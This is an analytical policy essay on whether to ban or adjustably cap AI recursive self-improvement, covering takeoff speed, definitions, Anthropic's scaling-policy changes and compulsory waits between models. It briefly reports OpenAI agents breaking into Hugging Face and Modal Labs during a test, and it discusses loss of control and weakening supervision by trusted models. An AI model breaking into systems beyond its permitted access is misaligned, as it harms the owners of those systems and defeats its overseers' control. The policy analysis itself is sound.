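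Slow rule-making also hinders supporters of a ban, who must get it through the same institutions. If a treaty takes several years and the loop might start within one or two, it is already late to begin negotiating one, and a national law or a temporary measure may be the only kind of ban that could take effect before the loop starts.

### Irreversible harm and late evidence

A fast loop makes a late rule more likely. A late rule would be bad but tolerable if a government could undo the harm, and worse if it could not. These are separate premises, so a person could accept one and doubt the other.

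Hastings-Woodhouse argues that an intelligence explosion would mark a point of no return, because if people lost control of AI systems during it, they could never regain it. This assumes that the new systems would have goals their developers did not intend. A fast loop does not guarantee that, but it would make it harder to prevent. One proposed safety method uses weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects it to become less workable in an explosion. In an open letter of 14 September 2026, Türk warned more broadly that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

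The fourth premise fits the present situation. Outsiders learn about automated research mainly from what companies and their employees choose to tell them. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) relied on an OpenAI employee for the news that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. METR, the evaluator, had far better access when Anthropic commissioned it to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Yet Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind METR's estimate, apparently because it might have helped competitors.

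Congress could require companies to hand over their internal measurements more easily than it could make a software loop slower to develop. The monitoring bill from Whitesides and Harrigan is meant to give the government its own view of those measurements. Better disclosure would weaken the case for a rule that ignores current evidence, but officials could have every figure a company holds and still not know what to expect from the next model. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement.

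Supporters of a bright line can treat that ignorance as a reason to take the judgement out of officials' hands, but legislators who write a ban in advance are no better informed. They would make the same judgement earlier, with less evidence, and the law would then preserve it. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the third premise. An unnecessary ban delays useful research, and a legislature can repeal it, whereas a loss of control might be permanent.

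### Who wants a ban, and on what grounds

The most prominent calls for early bans rest on speed less often than one might expect from the reaction-time argument. In a statement on 24 September 2026, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, demanded a halt to the development of the most dangerous AI capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement" (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). He also called for licences before AI systems are developed or released, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of companies that fail basic safety requirements from national markets.

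Aguirre's reason for a halt was that the companies "have already lost control of their products". That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Aguirre argued that such incidents showed companies could not regulate themselves, and did not mention how fast a self-improvement loop might run. Five days earlier, in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an explainer by the Associated Press, Aguirre had called it "really important" that the process speeds up as AI, which works so much faster than people, does more of it. Aguirre evidently expects a fast loop, but the statement's argument for a halt would hold even if the loop were slow.

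The institute's policy director made a narrower demand on 28 September. Brakel (2026), in *Statement*, wanted countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement at once, "until the research to make it safe has been done". On this view, a slow loop would give researchers more time to make self-improvement safe, but the restriction would stay until they had. Brakel credited the idea to Türk's letter. UN News's summary of the letter, in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), focuses on other measures, including compulsory incident reports, checks on AI capabilities and human rights assessments.

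Brakel was responding to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, which 22 leaders and ministers signed, including those of Norway, Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories noted warnings from scientists and executives that the pace of development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", but they did not ask for a ban or mention self-improvement. They asked for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

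Anyone who accepts the reaction-time argument will find that last proposal inadequate, because a meeting called after a system has crossed a threshold only begins the process of making a rule. In the example above, much of the improvement from a fast loop happens during that process. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not sign.

In July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders also raised fears about speed without calling for a ban, in an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". As quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, they warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Their warning is close to the second premise, but they wanted the means to pace development.

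Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the broadest prohibition. In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that governments should outlaw research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms, including research by people. A single paper in 2017 described an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips. If further breakthroughs made it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become far more intrusive and would fail sooner. They think a ban on publishing such algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, much as they would with someone enriching uranium in a garage.

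This argument is about irreversibility, since nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it has spread. It does not depend on a fast loop. If software efficiency kept doubling every six months, without accelerating, the hardware needed to reach a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody knows how many breakthroughs separate current systems from AI that can build smarter AI, and that it could be one or five. That uncertainty is about when a loop might start, and it supports acting early whatever the loop's speed.

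The 2025 red lines campaign also had mixed grounds. Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and large-scale manipulation, and said that meaningful human control would become harder to exert in the coming years. Supporters of a red line on self-improvement often argue that if nobody should build an uncontrollable superintelligence, nobody should build the system that would create one. AI companies have raised a different concern, misuse. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's safety policy on the risk that people could misuse models that accelerate AI progress to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely.

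Hastings-Woodhouse relies on speed more than the other writers do, but does not insist on a ban. The essay's options range from pausing work on the most powerful systems to compulsory testing and safety standards. Proof that the loop was slow would therefore address only part of the case for a ban. Aguirre would still be concerned about the companies' control of their systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares about consumer hardware.

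### Defining the forbidden act

The main objection to an early ban is that legislators cannot say clearly what it forbids. A rule that requires no fresh judgement needs a definition that officials can apply to a working laboratory, which is hard to draft when AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. The Associated Press found that some companies count any feedback from AI on improving a model as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job by itself.

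John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that past models have for years written code for the systems that produce the next ones. Companies have therefore been committing the offence for years under the broad definition. No company has yet committed it under the narrow one, and a company could stay within the law by employing someone to approve whatever the AI decided, which would barely slow the loop if that person approved every proposal within seconds.

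Most of the practices that worry supporters of a ban lie between these extremes. OpenAI's systems run experiments that people direct. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Khanna's planned bill would forbid models that "recursively self-improve", and a court could reasonably rule either way on each case. If the law instead set a permitted degree of autonomy, someone would have to measure it, and officials would again have to make the contestable judgement that a bright line was meant to avoid.

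The "self" in self-improvement is also hard to define. Salvaggio argues that how people draw the boundary around a system affects what they think it can do. A model might rewrite the tools around it, choose the training data for a different model, or design a test used to select among several candidates. The model doesn't edit itself in any of these cases, but all of them could contribute to the loop.

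Some developers and writers have tried to draw the line by subject. Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips, according to the document it published with the model in June (quoted in Willison, 2026). This shows that a company can sort requests by subject in practice. But Anthropic wrote the restriction partly to avoid helping less scrupulous developers, and its own researchers still use Claude to build Claude. A law that applied the same categories inside the company would cover much ordinary engineering.

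A limit based on the difficulty of the work would not last long. *RSI Is the New AGI*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Anthropic's figures for its coding tool on problems that Anthropic had sorted into four grades, from trivial to open-ended. Between September 2025 and May 2026, the tool's success rate rose from 65% to 90% on routine problems. On open-ended problems, where neither the solution nor the criteria for success were clear, it rose from less than 20% to 76%. A ban on automating open-ended work would have affected little of Anthropic's programming in September 2025 but a large part of it by May 2026.

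Another approach is to divide the loop into steps. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. A law based on this definition could require people to carry out one step, such as evaluation, and inspectors could check whether they had.

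The commentary on Huxiu develops this idea into five tiers:

| Tier | What AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra restrictions |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limited resources and permissions, with compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development process | A special licence and continuous audits |
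| 5 | Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development in principle, and the strictest safeguards and joint international evaluation for any experiment |

Only the top tier has anything close to a clear boundary, and the line between it and the tier below still depends on how much of the work people do. The commentary's more useful suggestion is to prevent any one system from controlling every stage of the loop and to require human approval for every major change. Inspectors could use tamper-proof logs to verify that no single system controlled every stage, without deciding how autonomous the laboratory was overall. They would still have trouble telling whether people had reviewed the changes carefully or approved them without scrutiny.

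A legislature could also forbid a level of capability instead of trying to define the process, using, for example, tests of whether AI can manage long software projects or run a small business. This would address the danger more directly. But a developer finds out that a model exceeds the limit only after building it, which is a serious weakness if the next model follows within weeks.

Work on a shared definition has only recently begun. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, started a project on self-improving AI with an initial grant of $875,000, and warned that there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". The first article in the project's series appeared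 in December 2026, when legislators had already been drafting bans for months. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

Supporters of a ban can reply that a law can stop the clearest cases without a perfect boundary. A company that let AI design, train and approve a successor without human involvement would break almost any version of the rule. Supporters can also accept a definition that is too broad, arguing that a mistaken prohibition is easier to reverse than a loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the broadest definition. They would forbid the research whether people or machines do it, so nobody would need to measure how autonomous a laboratory is. But officials would still have to separate forbidden algorithms from ordinary computer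 science, and the ban would outlaw a great deal of human research that has no part in any self-improvement loop.

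## Why does expecting gradual progress favour adjustable limits?

People who expect gradual progress think officials will have time to find out which research is dangerous, so they see little reason to accept a ban that also outlaws a lot of harmless research.

People who expect gradual progress think legislators should start with loose limits and let officials tighten or relax them as evidence comes in. If capabilities rise step by step over several years, they argue, weaker systems will cause small accidents before stronger ones can cause large ones, so officials will have warning. Officials will also learn from each step which activities are dangerous and which safeguards work. A ban written before they have learned this gives up the benefits of the research it covers and may forbid the wrong thing.

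Gradual progress favours adjustable limits only if it is both smooth and slow. If AI skipped the intermediate levels of capability, there would be no small accidents to learn from. If it passed through every level in four months, officials would get plenty of warning but have hardly any time to act on it.

### What each step teaches

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 gave some support to the premise about warning. It reached Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face and fell far short of a catastrophe, but it still alarmed OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.

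Officials could learn from the incident only because OpenAI disclosed it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues point out that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required the company to do so. Gradual progress produces warnings, but officials can't count on receiving them unless companies are required to report them.

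Anthropic's experience with biological risk casts more doubt on the premise about learning. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to its latest models because it could no longer show that the models were unlikely to help somebody make a biological weapon. More than nine months later, despite backing a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) explained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This happened at the ordinary pace of progress in 2025, without any takeoff. Officials can learn from each step only if testing keeps up with progress, and testing for some dangers is already too slow.

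Anthropic's history also supports the premise that a ban can forbid the wrong thing. In 2023 the company decided that a model able to survive and copy itself without human help should trigger stricter safeguards. By October 2024 it had concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not justify those safeguards, and it used the threshold to trigger further tests instead. A company can make that correction quickly, but a legislature that had put the 2023 threshold into a statute would have had to amend the law.

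An early ban on AI-led research could also stop research that makes AI safer. Fist and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which the company's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. A law that stopped AI from choosing experiments would have stopped this project too, unless its drafters had found a way to separate safety research from other AI research.

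### The parts of an adjustable limit

Anyone drafting an adjustable limit has to decide what quantity it restricts, what measurement changes it, how often it changes, and who may change it. For example, the California bill would restrict a share of computing power, while Amodei's proposal would restrict time.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a law caps the share of a company's research computing power that may go to AI-led experiments, meaning those that an AI system chooses and runs without a person approving each one. The cap starts at 40%. Every quarter, inspectors slip 100 harmful changes in among the changes that the company's AI proposes to its code, and count how many the company's reviewers catch. They also estimate the acceleration factor, which is the present rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period (here, the year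 before the law passed). The law then sets the next quarter's cap as follows:

- It rises by ten percentage points if reviewers catch at least 95 of the changes and the acceleration factor is no higher than 1.25.
- It halves if they catch fewer than 85 or the acceleration factor is above 1.5.
- Otherwise it stays where it is.

| Quarter | Harmful changes caught, out of 100 | Acceleration factor | Cap for the next quarter |
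|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 1.1 | 50% |
| 2 | 97 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 3 | 90 | 1.3 | 60% |
| 4 | 91 | 1.6 | 30% |
| 5 | 96 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 6 | 97 | 1.2 | 40% |

The company loses half its allowance after one bad quarter and needs three good ones to regain it. The drafters chose this asymmetry because they assumed that wrongly loosening the cap does more harm than wrongly tightening it.

Even so, chance would tend to loosen this cap. A company whose reviewers catch 92% of harmful changes on average would score 95 or more in nearly one in five quarters, and below 85 in fewer than one in a hundred. As long as progress stayed slow, the cap would therefore gradually rise even though the safeguards had not improved. Requiring two good quarters in a row would cut the chance of an undeserved rise to about one in thirty for each pair of quarters, but companies with excellent safeguards would also have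 to wait longer.

Deciding how often to reassess models involves a similar trade-off. Frequent assessments catch changes sooner but leave staff less time to do each one well. Anthropic at first planned to reassess its models after every three months of accumulated improvements, then changed the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed its teams to prioritize frequency.

"AI-led" is as hard to define as "self-improvement", but a mistake does less harm under a cap than under a ban. If inspectors wrongly count a tenth of a company's experiments as AI-led, the company has to shift some computing power under a cap, but could face criminal prosecution under a ban.

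Legislators must also decide how much discretion to give officials. If officials must follow the formula, legislators have made all the important decisions in advance, and the cap is close to a fixed rule with several preset levels. If officials may override the formula, they can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but companies can also lobby them to respond less. People who favour adjustable limits because officials will learn need to allow some discretion, since a formula written in advance cannot include what officials learn later.

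### From "normal technology" to pacing

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made one of the fullest cases for gradualism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these later steps to take decades. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

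Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is weakest for AI research. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a new tool, but an AI company that builds a better research assistant can start using it the same day. AI could therefore improve itself quickly inside a laboratory while the wider economy changes slowly. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in a joint essay with Lifland and others from the AI Futures Project. They accepted that very powerful general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

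The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter want adjustable limits, though they are not confident that progress will be gradual. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They cited the risk of a rapid acceleration and the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

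They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute went much further. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed its call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

The 2026 letter asked only for the option to slow down, so people with very different expectations could sign it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that an internationally coordinated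 slowdown or an indefinite ban might soon be urgently needed. The tools they asked for would help governments enforce a ban as well as a cap, so support for the letter is weak evidence of support for adjustable limits in particular.

Nate Soares, who wants all such research banned, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024. But he thought security measures would be futile once self-improvement began in earnest, and asked how oversight would solve the problem. If he is right, officials would learn little useful from each step, because the safeguards they were adjusting would not work at the capability levels that matter.

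### Recommendations for any takeoff speed

Fist and colleagues examined the letter's reasoning in August 2026 and found empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research. They found the dangers harder to measure, and thought the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. They proposed a conditional version, in which the government would identify the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for it. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, stronger defences for society or wider use of existing AI. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

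They do not think present evidence justifies imposing this, so they propose 23 preparatory measures instead. They call these "low-regret" because each should be cheap, or useful for some other reason, even if AI never automates its own research. Choosing measures this way protects against acting too early, but it does not show that they would be enough in a fast takeoff, so they need to be sorted by a second test.

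Many of the proposed measures would help at any speed. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases are useful whether the attacker's AI took six months or six years to develop. Whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, are also useful at either speed. The Institute for Progress also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and to let it place staff inside the companies. Officials already working in a laboratory would notice a fast self-improvement loop sooner than those waiting for a quarterly report.

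One recommendation is for CAISI to write guidelines that set thresholds for unacceptable risk, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and explain how to move people and computing power out of dangerous work. If progress is gradual, CAISI can correct the guidelines after each new model. In a fast takeoff, officials would probably have to use whatever draft existed when it began, so the guidelines would help only if CAISI had already finished them and got the thresholds roughly right.

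The measures that involve building things fit a slow takeoff best. They include a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify, tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and more electricity for American data centres. A software-only loop could finish before most of this was ready. More electricity and data centres might also make such a loop more powerful, because more chips would be available when it starts. Fist and colleagues include them because a larger American lead would give the United States more time and leverage, which is valuable if the takeoff is slow enough for the country to use its lead to proceed cautiously.

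### How competition loosens a limit

An official who can tighten a limit can usually loosen it too, and competition creates constant pressure to loosen it. The clearest example so far comes from a company that set limits on itself.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had all the parts of an adjustable limit. It restricted the training and release of new models based on tests of what they could do. The company repeated those tests at intervals, and its board could change the rules. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities got ahead of safeguards.

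Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development only when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It replaced the old commitment with a list of non-binding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

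Anthropic gave three reasons. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, as had happened with biology. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no company could meet the highest requirements alone, since RAND, a research organisation, had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

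Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, a great sacrifice with little public benefit. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them. He does not think the company's judgements were unreasonable, but he did not want its measurements to depend on people resisting that pressure.

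Williams and Freund accept much of this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, but still see serious drawbacks. They think that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Other companies copied the original policy and may now copy the retreat. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they note that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar safeguards.

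Other critics are less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. A commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

Later events strengthen the critics' case. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026, less than nine months after removing the commitment, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on what it expects of future models and does not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold, so the old policy might not have forced a pause. But the company had removed the policy's most burdensome consequence shortly before the question of applying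 it arose.

The changes have not all gone in one direction. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause when the policy did not require it. At the end of November, it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This was a real tightening, though the company can reverse it at any time.

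A statutory limit would remove part of the problem because it would bind every company in the country. In the invented example, no company could raise its own cap, and none would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying. Foreign competitors could still go faster, and the agency would face the political climate that Anthropic described.

Supporters of adjustable limits can reply that fixed rules get repealed too. In 1919 the United States wrote the prohibition of alcohol into its constitution, which is very hard to amend, but repealed it in 1933. Anthropic's history also fits this reply, because the company kept the safeguards it could manage and abandoned the requirement to stop, which was the most rigid part of its policy. Karnofsky expects any company to drop such a commitment once it becomes clearly burdensome.

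Severe consequences also give people a reason to distort the measurements. In the invented example, a company that reports an acceleration factor of 1.6 loses half its allowance. If the rule instead shut down its research at 1.5, the company would have a much stronger reason to report 1.4.

A cap is easier to weaken unnoticed than a ban, however. A legislature has to repeal a ban in public, usually after a debate and a recorded vote. An agency can weaken a cap by counting fewer experiments as AI-led, making the planted changes in its tests easier to catch or choosing a baseline for the acceleration factor that favours companies, and few people outside the industry would notice. Drafters could make this harder by letting the agency tighten the cap on its own but requiring a legislative vote to change the formula, the tests or the definitions in a company's favour. Correction would then be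 slower if the original formula turned out to be too strict.

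## How much time would a graduated limit buy in a fast takeoff?

A fast loop is a serious problem for a cap that tightens only after inspectors have seen something go wrong, because officials would still be studying one quarter's measurements when the company was two generations further on. This common objection to adjustable limits applies less to a compulsory wait, which starts automatically each time a company finishes a much better model. Anthropic proposed such a wait for the whole industry in November 2026 and adopted a shorter one itself, so it is possible to estimate how much time a wait would gain.

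### Anthropic's proposals and delays

Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks powerful AI has great benefits, companies can build it safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he wants companies to slow down, and he proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

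Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Pretraining will start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. The company has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that over 100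 staff are moving to safety work.

Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The passage appears in a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter there asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether this is true. Even if the delay is genuine, Amodei's comparison measures how far Anthropic might fall behind its rivals, not how long the delay postpones dangerous AI.

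David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*). The charge is more plausible for the plan's compulsory audits and risk assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, than for the wait, which would mainly affect whoever had just built a much more capable model. Sacks had argued in September that product liability should discipline AI companies, without government approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants to keep liability but doubts that it is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, shares that doubt because the companies' incentives do not line up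 with safety.

### How long the delays would postpone dangerous AI

The AI Futures Project added these measures to its takeoff model the day after Amodei published them. The model projects AI progress from computing power, research labour, and "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments. In the model, the stock of computing power nearly triples every year, however fast AI improves. Lifland compared trajectories with and without each measure and reported the median delays, though the results varied widely.

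| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait kept throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |

The figure of two to three days is for one company's decision to postpone one training run, and does not measure the effect of the proposed law. It is probably so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so the company can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use them in the January run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The figure also leaves out any benefit from better security, which was one of the main reasons Amodei gave for postponing the run.

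The estimate for the legal wait is generous in another way. Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Even under those assumptions, a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by only about the length of one wait.

All these estimates depend on how fast AI would improve in the model without any rule. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a related model that separates two kinds of research taste: judging which small experiments will work at full scale, and judging which measured gains are useful in practice. When both improve quickly, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027. When the second improves at a sixth of that rate, because useful results are harder to measure, it arrives in February 2029. That 20-month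 difference is several times the effect of the proposed wait.

### The arithmetic of a compulsory wait

To isolate the effect of a wait, suppose every generation doubles effective compute and its successor is ready as soon as the wait ends. A 90-day wait then allows about four generations a year, which multiplies effective compute about 17 times. A 60-day wait allows about six, which multiplies it 68 times. The table also shows the nine-month wait that *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested in August.

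| Wait | Generations a year | Yearly gain if each generation doubles effective compute | Yearly gain if each multiplies it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 70 million times | Beyond any plausible physical limit |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 68 times | 1.2 million times |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 17 times | 11,000 times |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 2.5 times | 22 times |

These are upper limits on growth for each size of step, because developers also need time to design and train a successor. If designing and training took another 90 days after a 90-day wait, there would be two generations a year, and doublings would bring a fourfold annual gain. That is roughly how fast software alone was improving in early 2025. The 14-day row is unrealistic because, with so short a wait, training would usually take up most of the cycle.

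How much a wait slows the loop therefore depends on how fast the loop would otherwise run. Eth and Davidson guessed that software efficiency would double every month or two once AI did all the research. If it doubled every two months, it would rise 64-fold in a year, and a 60-day wait that allowed one doubling per generation would hardly slow the loop. Monthly doublings would bring a gain of about 4,000-fold, which the same wait would cut to 68-fold.

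A legal wait also sets a minimum time between generations of AI. In Ord's analysis for Forethought, such a minimum is enough to rule out growth towards infinity at a fixed date. Applying that result to a legal wait is an inference, because Ord did not set out to assess policy responses. The inference holds only if the wait covers every way AI can improve AI, and even then growth could be faster than any exponential.

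The accelerating loop used earlier to test a late ban is one possible example of such growth. Its *r* is 2 and its first doubling takes six months. Suppose a law already in force requires the AI doing the research to be no better than the company's best model was 14, 60 or 90 days earlier. The table shows how many months after the start of the loop software efficiency has improved by each amount.

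| Wait | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 14 days | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| 60 days | 18 | 25 | 31 |
| 90 days | 19 | 28 | 36 |

The 90-day wait adds well over a year to the time needed for a ten-thousandfold gain. After 18 months, software is about eight times as efficient as at the start, the same as under steady growth. Without the wait, it would be nearly seventy times as efficient. A legislature that needed 18 months to pass a stricter law would therefore be in a much better position with the wait in place.

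These delays are longer than Lifland's because the example covers a different stretch of progress. It begins when AI already does all the research and continues through a ten-thousandfold gain, whereas Lifland's model starts from the present and stops at two levels of ability.

The wait becomes less adequate as the loop continues, because each model waits as long as the last but does far more research afterward. Software improves by about 30% in the first 90 days and roughly tenfold in the 90 days before the ten-thousandfold mark, and it would improve more than thirtyfold in the 90 days after that.

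### Ways around a wait

A company could make large gains without finishing a new model that triggered the rule. It could rewrite the tools around an older model, give it more time on each task, or run more copies of it. It could also release a series of small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project, 2026) offers a definition that closes part of this gap: a company may use only AI that is no more capable than what it had trained a set number of months earlier. Officials would then compare capabilities instead of deciding which upgrades counted as new models.

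A wait restricts the quality of the AI doing the research but not the supply of chips, so buying more chips would also help a company make progress during it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. If labour stayed the same, doubling the computing power would make progress about 37% faster.

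If every new model brings a 90-day wait, a company has a reason to hold back small improvements and combine them in one large upgrade. If each generation multiplied effective compute by ten instead of two, the wait would have to grow from 90 days to about 300 to keep yearly growth at 17 times. The agency in Amodei's plan could lengthen the wait, but officials would have to notice that the steps were growing and act before the next one. Larger jumps between models are also dangerous because, as Ord points out, they give society less chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

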